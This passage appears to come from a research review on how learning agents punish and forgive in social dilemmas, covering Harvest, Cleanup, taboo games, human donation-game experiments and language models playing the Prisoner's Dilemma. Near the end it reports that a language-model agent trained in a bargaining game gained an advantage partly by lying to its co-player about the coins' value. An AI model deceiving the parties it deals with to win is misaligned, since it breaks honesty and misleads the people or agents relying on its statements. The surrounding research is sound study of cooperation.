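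Envy works by motivating agents to fine others with the beam. An agent that overharvests pulls ahead at that moment, which gives an envious agent a reason to fine it immediately. When the experimenters delayed the envy signal, it no longer helped. Fines did not solve Cleanup because fining an agent for idling among the apples does not by itself make cleaning more attractive.

Each hit fines the target 50 points and takes one point from the shooter, so the group loses the value of 51 apples. Harvest groups with envious agents lost a great deal of their reward this way. Agents lose nothing when they miss, so they have little reason to aim carefully.

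Hughes and colleagues did not measure how long an envious agent keeps punishing the same target, but their formula allows a rough estimate. Suppose the running totals shrink by 5% per step, and that an overharvester's total is normally 6 and an envious agent's is 2. A fine lowers the overharvester's total to −44. If both keep earning at their usual rates, the overharvester needs about 50 steps to get ahead again, and until then the envious agent has no motive to fine it. If the overharvester cuts back for good, it may never get far enough ahead to attract another fine. Punishment from envy should therefore consist of single fines with long gaps between them, and end when the offender stops doing better than the punisher.

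A group in which every agent is envious could behave very differently. If the overharvester is envious too, it now trails four co-players by 46 points each and incurs an envy penalty of 230 points per step. Fining any one of them costs 1 point and removes 57.5 points of that penalty, so it has a strong incentive to fine agents that have done nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues suggest that punishers avoid each other because they risk retaliation, which would leave more of the fines for defectors. They also note that, in Harvest, the behaviour that keeps an agent away from a punisher may be cooperative.

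### Mistaking high rewards for bad conduct

An envious agent responds to what others earn, not to how they earned it. Demir and colleagues built versions of these games in which some agents naturally earn more than others. Methods based on equal rewards then penalised agents that were cooperating fully, and could encourage poorer agents to defect in order to close the gap. The researchers' remedy compares each agent with its own record. It replaces the running total e with

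(e − lowest value so far) / (highest value so far − lowest value so far)

Combined with changes that give more weight to more influential agents and use only local information, this produced cooperation faster in the unequal games.

Combined with a heavy fine, the formula could accidentally create something like a grudge. An agent whose total has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 6 has a score of 0.6. A fine of 50 takes its total to −44, which becomes its lowest value for the rest of the game. When the total returns to 6, the score is 0.93. The agent would then look better off than an unfined agent with the same income, and envious co-players would have more reason to fine it again.

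In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) gave agents both a preference for equal rewards and a direct concern for what others earn. The agents also learned from expected future rewards rather than past ones. In Cleanup and Harvest, with the same 50-point fine, these agents earned more in total and shared it more equally than inequity-averse agents. Wei and colleagues think altruism made agents contribute and fairness made the contributions mutual. An agent that counts part of a co-player's loss as its own also has less reason to fine anyone.

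### Harmless rules as practice

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for punishing. Their game is simpler than Harvest, with plenty of berries for all eight players. Each berry is normally worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. In some populations this berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour in a way that only the other agents could see.

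When an agent fires the beam, it loses 20 points and the target loses 35. A shooter that hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Shooting therefore increases the shooter's expected score if the chance that the target is marked exceeds 20/35, or 57%.

Populations learned these skills in a regular order. They first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and finally learned to avoid the taboo berry. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too late for them to connect it with the berry.

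The researchers then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". Agents broke taboos more often at first, which gave everyone more practice in punishing. They then learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster and more reliably than agents with only the useful taboo. Their groups also earned more in the middle part of training, although every correct punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79).

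The extra rule also helped keep punishment directed at marked agents. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) report in an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, that some populations with one taboo relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, while populations with two taboos did not. Each hit on an unmarked agent reduces the group's score by 55 points.

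To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues switched off learning, placed an agent in an empty room with one marked agent for 30 steps, and timed how soon it fired. Agents that had trained with the harmless rule fired sooner. This is the nearest thing to a controlled test of punishment in any of these studies, but it covers only the first shot. Leaving the pair together afterwards would show whether the shooter fires again. It probably wouldn't, because a hit removes the mark and another shot would lose 20 points.

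The experiment is more informative about enforcing rules than about reciprocity, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it and what counts as an offence is built into the game.

### Norms learned from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents decide what counts as an offence. Every agent has access to a record of who could have zapped whom, whether they did, and what the potential punisher saw. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish in a given situation. An agent earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier puts the chance of punishment at 50% or more, and loses twice that amount for zapping when the chance is lower.

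The researchers used two games from Melting Pot. One is a form of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the group concentrates on removing one kind. The other is Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen agents can replant berries as red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned. Eating can turn it grey, so grey agents are usually free riders.

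Groups with the classifier concentrated more on a single colour or kind of pollution than ordinary learners did, and earned more even after losses from punishment. They zapped about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from better use of the beam.

These agents amplify whatever pattern of zapping first arises by chance. In some runs the pattern favoured blue berries, which no agent prefers, and the group settled on blue. Accurate enforcement can therefore also protect a poor norm, since the others would have had a reason to zap an agent that then planted red or green, even though a switch to either colour would have been better for half the group.

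The classifier also had to stop learning early in training. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once free riding is rare, many of the remaining zaps may be exploratory shots at cooperators, from which the classifier could learn that the group disapproves of cooperating. They also suggest that the classifier may forget how to recognise an offence that is no longer in its training data.

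Bonuses for punishing can also lead agents to punish indiscriminately. When Tang and colleagues ran a norm-based method with such a bonus in Coins, both agents ended up punishing every action to collect it and never learned to pick up coins.

### Penalties set by a formula

Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, gives no bonus. It sets fines by a fixed formula, so agents do not have to discover that punishing is worthwhile.

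An agent learns to recognise harmful moves by training a network to choose the co-player's moves so that the agent earns as little as possible. A small bonus for variety keeps the network from settling on one move too soon. With five possible moves, any move that the trained network would choose more than a fifth of the time counts as a defection. The fine is proportional to that probability and is largest for the move the network would choose most often. In a public goods game with two levels of partial contribution, agents that gave nothing received the full fine, partial contributors received 79% or 70% of it, and full contributors received none.

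To decide how often to fine a co-player, the agent divides time into windows and counts a window as a failure if the co-player's defections were frequent and did not clearly fall. The chance that it punishes a defection is then

1 − (failed windows) / (all windows so far)

If a co-player defects for nine windows in a row, the method treats the first as a success by default and the other eight as failures, so the chance of punishment drops to 1/9. If the co-player then cooperates for ten windows and defects again, the chance is 1 − 8/19, or 58%. A co-player with a clean record would face certain punishment for the same offence. Unlike a grudge, the agent's long memory therefore makes it less likely to punish a past offender.

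Tang and colleagues calculate how large a fine must be to make contributing worthwhile in a public goods game with five agents. Each agent decides whether to put 1 point into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, a net loss of 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor δ points, an agent is better off contributing when 4δ is above 0.4, or δ is above 0.1. In simulations with δ = 0.3, agents cooperated fully even when the punisher lost 1.4 points for each fine it imposed. With δ = 0.2, they cooperated fully only when the punisher lost 0.4 points or less.

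Besides Coins, the researchers tested three gridworld games. In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives all four agents 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4. In Stag Hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join at least one other agent to catch a stag worth 10 shared points. In Foraging, some of the twelve agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points. Taking them permanently lowers the value of common berries from 3 points to 1. The table gives the group's total reward, excluding fines and their costs.

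| Game | Full method | Untrained detector | Every defection punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

As in Coins, nearly all the benefit depended on recognising defection. Adjusting the chance of punishment made no difference among learners, because they soon stopped defecting. Against a scripted co-player that always defected, however, the full method imposed fines less and less, while the version that punished every defection kept doing so.

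Tang and colleagues did not test their detector in Cleanup or Harvest, where it might work less well. Its training objective, as written, counts only the punisher's reward at the moment of the co-player's move. That works for a stolen coin, which lowers the punisher's reward immediately, but an agent that eats the last apple in a patch lowers the others' rewards only later. The method did work with a delayed harm in Foraging, so it might work with this one too.

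### What brings a punishment to an end

None of these five research groups ran a forced-deviation test, so the last column of the table is an inference from each game's rules and the motive behind each hit, not a record of what agents did after an offender reformed.

| Agents | Motive for a hit | Cost to the target | When the motive ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | More apples for the shooter | 25 steps out of the game | When the target stays away from the apples |
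| Hughes and colleagues (envy) | Being behind the target | 50 points | When the target is no longer ahead |
| Köster and colleagues | Bounty of 15 points | 35 points | After one hit, which removes the mark |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Bonus for agreeing with the group | 25 steps frozen, with a heavier penalty for a second hit | When the target changes colour |
| Tang and colleagues | Built-in formula | Up to 2.1 points, depending on the game | When the harmful moves stop |

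Only the territorial agents have a reason to keep punishing an offender that has reformed. In the other designs, that reason disappears once the target has been penalised, falls behind or changes its behaviour, so grim punishment would be surprising. It could still appear if agents misidentify offences, for example if a classifier starts to treat cooperation as one.

To hold a grudge, an agent has to tell its co-players apart and remember which of them offended. Most of these designs make that unnecessary by displaying the relevant facts as a mark, a colour or a running total. Punishers can ignore whatever the display leaves out. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, a free rider that plants the approved berry takes on the berry's colour at once, and its earlier idling no longer shows. Agents then forgive because they see only the latest move, as in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments with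 partner choice. Evidence of good conduct disappears just as quickly, so an agent that cleans for a long time and then eats one apple may turn grey and look like a free rider.

The effect of punishment also depends on the rules for repeated hits. In Köster and colleagues' game, a mark means that an agent has not yet been punished for an offence, so the first hit clears the mark. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, the first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and creates a mark, which fades after 50 steps without another hit. A second hit during those 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it for 25 steps. While frozen, the target cannot plant or clean anything to change its colour, but others may still earn their bonus for zapping it. One offence could therefore bring two punishments before the offender has had any chance to reform.

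### Patches that never grow back

In Harvest, a single lapse can do lasting damage even among agents that forgive immediately. Suppose a patch has one apple left, with twelve empty spots close enough for that apple to help them regrow. If no one eats it, each spot has a 0.5% chance of growing an apple per step at Hughes and colleagues' regrowth rate. The chance that at least one spot does so is about 6% per step, so the first new apple appears after 17 steps on average, and later ones come faster. If an agent eats the last apple, it gains 1 point and the patch stays bare until the game resets. A fine one step later may deter the next offence, but it cannot restore the patch.

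A stripped Harvest patch stays bare, but Cleanup can recover. Even if waste has stopped apples from growing altogether, they grow back once the group starts cleaning again. Geng and colleagues' two-state environment, whose stability conditions match those of grim trigger, also recovers as soon as both agents cooperate.

A drop in reward that lasts for the rest of a Harvest game is therefore weak evidence of grim reciprocity. If an agent strips a large patch at step 200, the group may collect fewer apples for the remaining 800 steps even if no other agent retaliates. Even a lasting rise in beam hits would not prove grim reciprocity. Perolat and colleagues' agents first used the beam when apples were scarce, so depletion alone could start a conflict that continues until the game resets.

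A forced-deviation test in Harvest would need to separate these causes, and none of the studies described here has tried to. An experimenter could make one trained agent strip a patch, then return control to it and count how often the others hit it. In a second set of games, the experimenter would put the apples back immediately after the agent stripped the patch. In a third, the apples would vanish with no agent responsible. If the others keep hitting the offender after the apples have returned, and hit it more than they hit anyone else, they are punishing it for what it did. If hits rise just as much when the apples vanish with no agent responsible, the cause is scarcity.

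## Comparisons with human players and language models

Experiments with people offer a check on the simulations, because people also learn from experience and nobody programmed their reciprocity. When people know that partners can defect by accident, they usually overlook a first defection, and some return to cooperation after punishing. But hardly anyone plays win-stay, lose-shift, the forgiving strategy that pairs of Q-learners usually reach. Language models are a weaker check, because how readily they forgive depends on the model and the prompt. In one set of experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning trained them to defect.

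### People who expect mistakes

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) paid 384 people to play the repeated donation game. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. A computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8 in the main sessions and 1/16 or zero in others. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. At an error rate of 1/8, two players who both intend to cooperate actually do so in only 77% of rounds.

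The main sessions used benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4, while the sessions with fewer or no errors used only 4. The table compares the three error rates at that ratio. Its last two columns are estimates from fitting a list of strategies to people's moves. Many strategies, including unconditional cooperation, count as both lenient and forgiving.

| Error rate | Cooperated right after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation in a given round after punishing | Share using lenient strategies | Share using forgiving strategies |
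|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 40% | 53% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% | 78% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 63% | 57% |

Errors made people more lenient, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. It is unclear why the lower error rate had the larger effect. A 32% rate of return to cooperation per round could mean that everyone forgives after about three rounds, or that some people forgive at once and others never do.

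Leniency became common at a lower payoff ratio than forgiveness did. At an error rate of 1/8, the share of lenient strategies rose from 18% at a ratio of 1.5 to 62% at a ratio of 2, then stayed there. The share of forgiving strategies was 29% at a ratio of 2 and rose to 57% at a ratio of 4. At a ratio of 2, an estimated 46% of people used lenient versions of grim trigger, which defect forever after two or three consecutive rounds containing a defection. This fits the stability theory, in which a short punishment deters defection only if cooperation is valuable enough.

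Strict grim trigger was rarer. At a ratio of 4, its share was 15% without errors and 3% or 4% with them. Games of eight rounds are too short to distinguish a long punishment from a permanent one, so some of these people may have been planning only a long one.

Errors can even make a lenient grim strategy stable. Suppose both players defect forever after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without errors, either player can safely defect once, so the strategy is not an equilibrium. Errors make a deliberate defection risky because an accident in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, at a ratio of 4, the strategy is an equilibrium if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%.

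Win-stay, lose-shift is also an equilibrium at a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, but there was no sign that anyone used it. It would have been a poor choice because about 23% of the players always defected, and it cooperates with a constant defector every other round. In simulations against the mix of strategies that people used, it earned about 15% less than tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only after two defections in a row. Strict grim trigger earned 19% less than tit-for-two-tats. Pairs of Q-learners can settle on win-stay, lose-shift because each learner meets only one partner.

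People also had longer memories than most of the simulated learners. If the chance of another round is treated as the discount factor, Meylahn and Schäfer's rule predicts that Q-learners that remember one round would mostly defect at this ratio and error rate, but people cooperated in 59% of rounds. Across the sessions with errors, about 65% of people used strategies that look back more than one round.

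The constant defectors earned 29% less than players using tit-for-two-tats would have, but many of them had rarely tried cooperating and so could not discover this. Q-learners that explore too little have the same problem. The amounts people gave away in a separate task did not consistently predict leniency or forgiveness, so generosity towards strangers does not seem to explain who forgave. FORRT's database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication of the experiment, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

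### People and agents in Cleanup

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven games in which every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In another seven games, the other players all looked alike and each player could see only their own cleaning. People cleaned more and collected more apples when they were identifiable.

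The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition. Besides the points for apples, each agent received a reputation reward that compared its recent cleaning, c, with the group's average, c̄:

reputation reward = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

The weight on cleaning less than average, α, was between 2.4 and 3.0, and the weight on cleaning more than average, β, was between 0.16 and 0.20. Cleaning less than average therefore lowered an agent's reward about fifteen times as much as cleaning more than average by the same amount. Like the people, the agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable.

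This motive gives agents little reason to hold a grudge. Suppose all five agents have a cleaning score of 10 and one drops to zero, which lowers the average to 8. With weights in the middle of their ranges, the shirker loses 21.6 points of reputation reward, while each of the others loses only 0.36. The shirker has a strong reason to start cleaning again, and the others have only a slight reason to clean less. Once the shirker resumes, the average recovers and the others no longer have that reason, so cooperation can return without any agent punishing or forgiving another.

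The effect of anonymity on the agents was largely built in, since the anonymous agents received corrupted data about cleaning, which left little usable information for calculating their reputation reward. How they shared the work is more informative because the reward did not specify it. Both people and agents took turns at the river more when they were identifiable, and groups that took turns more also earned more. Neither people nor agents divided the river into territories. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same experiment, suggests that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing the river. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others can see that apples will soon run short unless somebody takes over.

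Turn-taking requires players to accept that someone who has stopped cleaning may have finished a turn. This tolerance is not evidence of forgiveness after a real defection. People could also fine one another, which took 4 points from the punisher and 40 from the target. The main analyses cover how much, where and when groups cleaned, but not what happened to a player who shirked and then resumed. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues claim only that their model reproduces the human behaviour, not that reputation explains it.

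### Prompted language models

Language models learn to predict text, including many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Experimenters usually describe the game in a prompt, list the moves so far and ask for the next one.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the story around the game made little difference, although cooperation was somewhat more common in two versions that paid in coins. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperation. In the 2023 preprint, it did so in round 3.

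GPT-4's continued defection after its partner defected once looks like grim trigger, but the test cannot establish that. Mutual cooperation earned 8 points per round and defecting against a cooperator earned 10, so GPT-4 got 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, when cooperating would have earned it 72. Win-stay, lose-shift would also have produced the same moves after the partner's defection. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which was the most profitable choice. The sentence about mistakes is better evidence on forgiveness, because it changed GPT-4's behaviour without further training.

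In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which games had a fixed chance of ending after each round. One tournament included three small models that are now well out of date, a random player, and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. All three cooperated about 99% of the time after mutual cooperation.

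| Model | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Average rounds to recover from a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, on the assumption that two copies of a model play each other and respond only to the previous round. Games in this tournament averaged about nine rounds, so two copies of Gemini would rarely restore cooperation before the game ended, even though their rule never makes punishment permanent.

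The models could see up to 20 earlier moves, and their averages varied with the opponents they faced. In a tournament of mostly scripted strategies, with the same chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated after only 16% of one-sided defections by its opponent, and Gemini after 3%. When the experimenters kept adding a random player to that tournament, the rates rose to 23% and 11%. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

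More recent models vary at least as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models that played ten-round games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated even after a partner had defected, while Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated until the last round and then defected. Claude Opus 4.6's 71.5% rate could come from forgiveness or from cooperating whatever the partner does. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

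Whether a model cooperates more with a lasting partner is a better sign of reciprocity. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Taken together, five families of openly available models cooperated slightly less with a lasting partner. Most of them cooperated more than people did in both conditions, so their high cooperation rates probably did not depend on the chance to reciprocate.

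Language models may also recognise the game and repeat material about it from their training data. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), models recommended tit-for-tat by name as an effective strategy. GPT-4o identified a modified version of the game as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without being told, but then got some of the payoffs wrong. Forgiving play in response to a prompt is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning alone would produce.

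*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe complete strategies, and turned these into computer programs. A reader can check such a program directly for a rule that ends punishment. But the program shows what a model recommends when asked to design a strategy, which may differ from how it would play move by move.

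### Language models trained on social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) further trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using rewards from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two bargaining games. The researchers called the moves A and B and never named the Prisoner's Dilemma, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read.

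With ordinary reinforcement learning, every model became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' scores started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell towards it, so a cooperative start was not enough to preserve cooperation. Each model trained against itself, without the varied learning rates that helped Wolfe and Plotkin's populations. Under ordinary learning, agents that also trained against older versions of themselves still averaged exactly 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

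The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, a learning-aware method. It replaces the usual credit for a move with

A + βγ × A′ × (discounted sum of the agent's earlier values of A)

Here A is how much better the agent did from that move onwards than in comparable games, and A′ is the same for the co-player. If the agent has recently been doing badly, the sum is negative and moves that hurt the co-player earn extra credit, while if it has been doing well, moves that help the co-player earn it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma γ was 0.9, so each earlier round counted for 10% less than the one after it. The learning rule encourages both retaliation and a return to cooperation, so these agents reciprocate partly by design. Training requires information about both players' rewards, but the finished agent does not need it.

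In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points with each other, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. They cooperated with a constant cooperator and lost only the first round to a constant defector. In Trust-and-Split, the harder of the bargaining games, players can send messages before each claims a share of ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, but neither knows at first which role it has. The pair earns the most if the players tell each other the truth and the one who values the coins more takes them all. The table gives average points per round.

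| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for the pair's total | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The average for Advantage Alignment includes some failures. Two of the eight training runs in each bargaining game ended in greedy play, and one run in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable. Training Olmo, a model from another family, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings failed in all three runs.

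Piche and colleagues give examples of recovery from a defection but did not measure it systematically. In one Prisoner's Dilemma game, the trained agent defected once after its partner defected, then cooperated again when the partner did. In one game of the simpler bargaining task, the trained agent punished a greedy claim for two rounds and then cooperated again. The agents were not playing grim trigger in these games, but a few chosen examples do not show how often they forgave or whether all the successful runs learned to forgive.

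The average scores also do not show whether the agents are forgiving or grim. Two grim agents would also average 2.96 in ten-round games if one of them defected by mistake in about one game in 24. A forced-deviation test would be easy to run because the agents read the game as text, so an experimenter would only have to change one move in the record.

New agents that learned against fixed opponents in Trust-and-Split provide some indirect evidence of forgiveness. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model not trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps, partly by lying about which player valued the coins more. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner came to cooperate. Cooperation would probably have been harder to learn against a grim opponent, as in Coins. The evidence is weak because a learner that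 starts as a language model may make few greedy claims at first, and could then learn to cooperate even with a grim partner.
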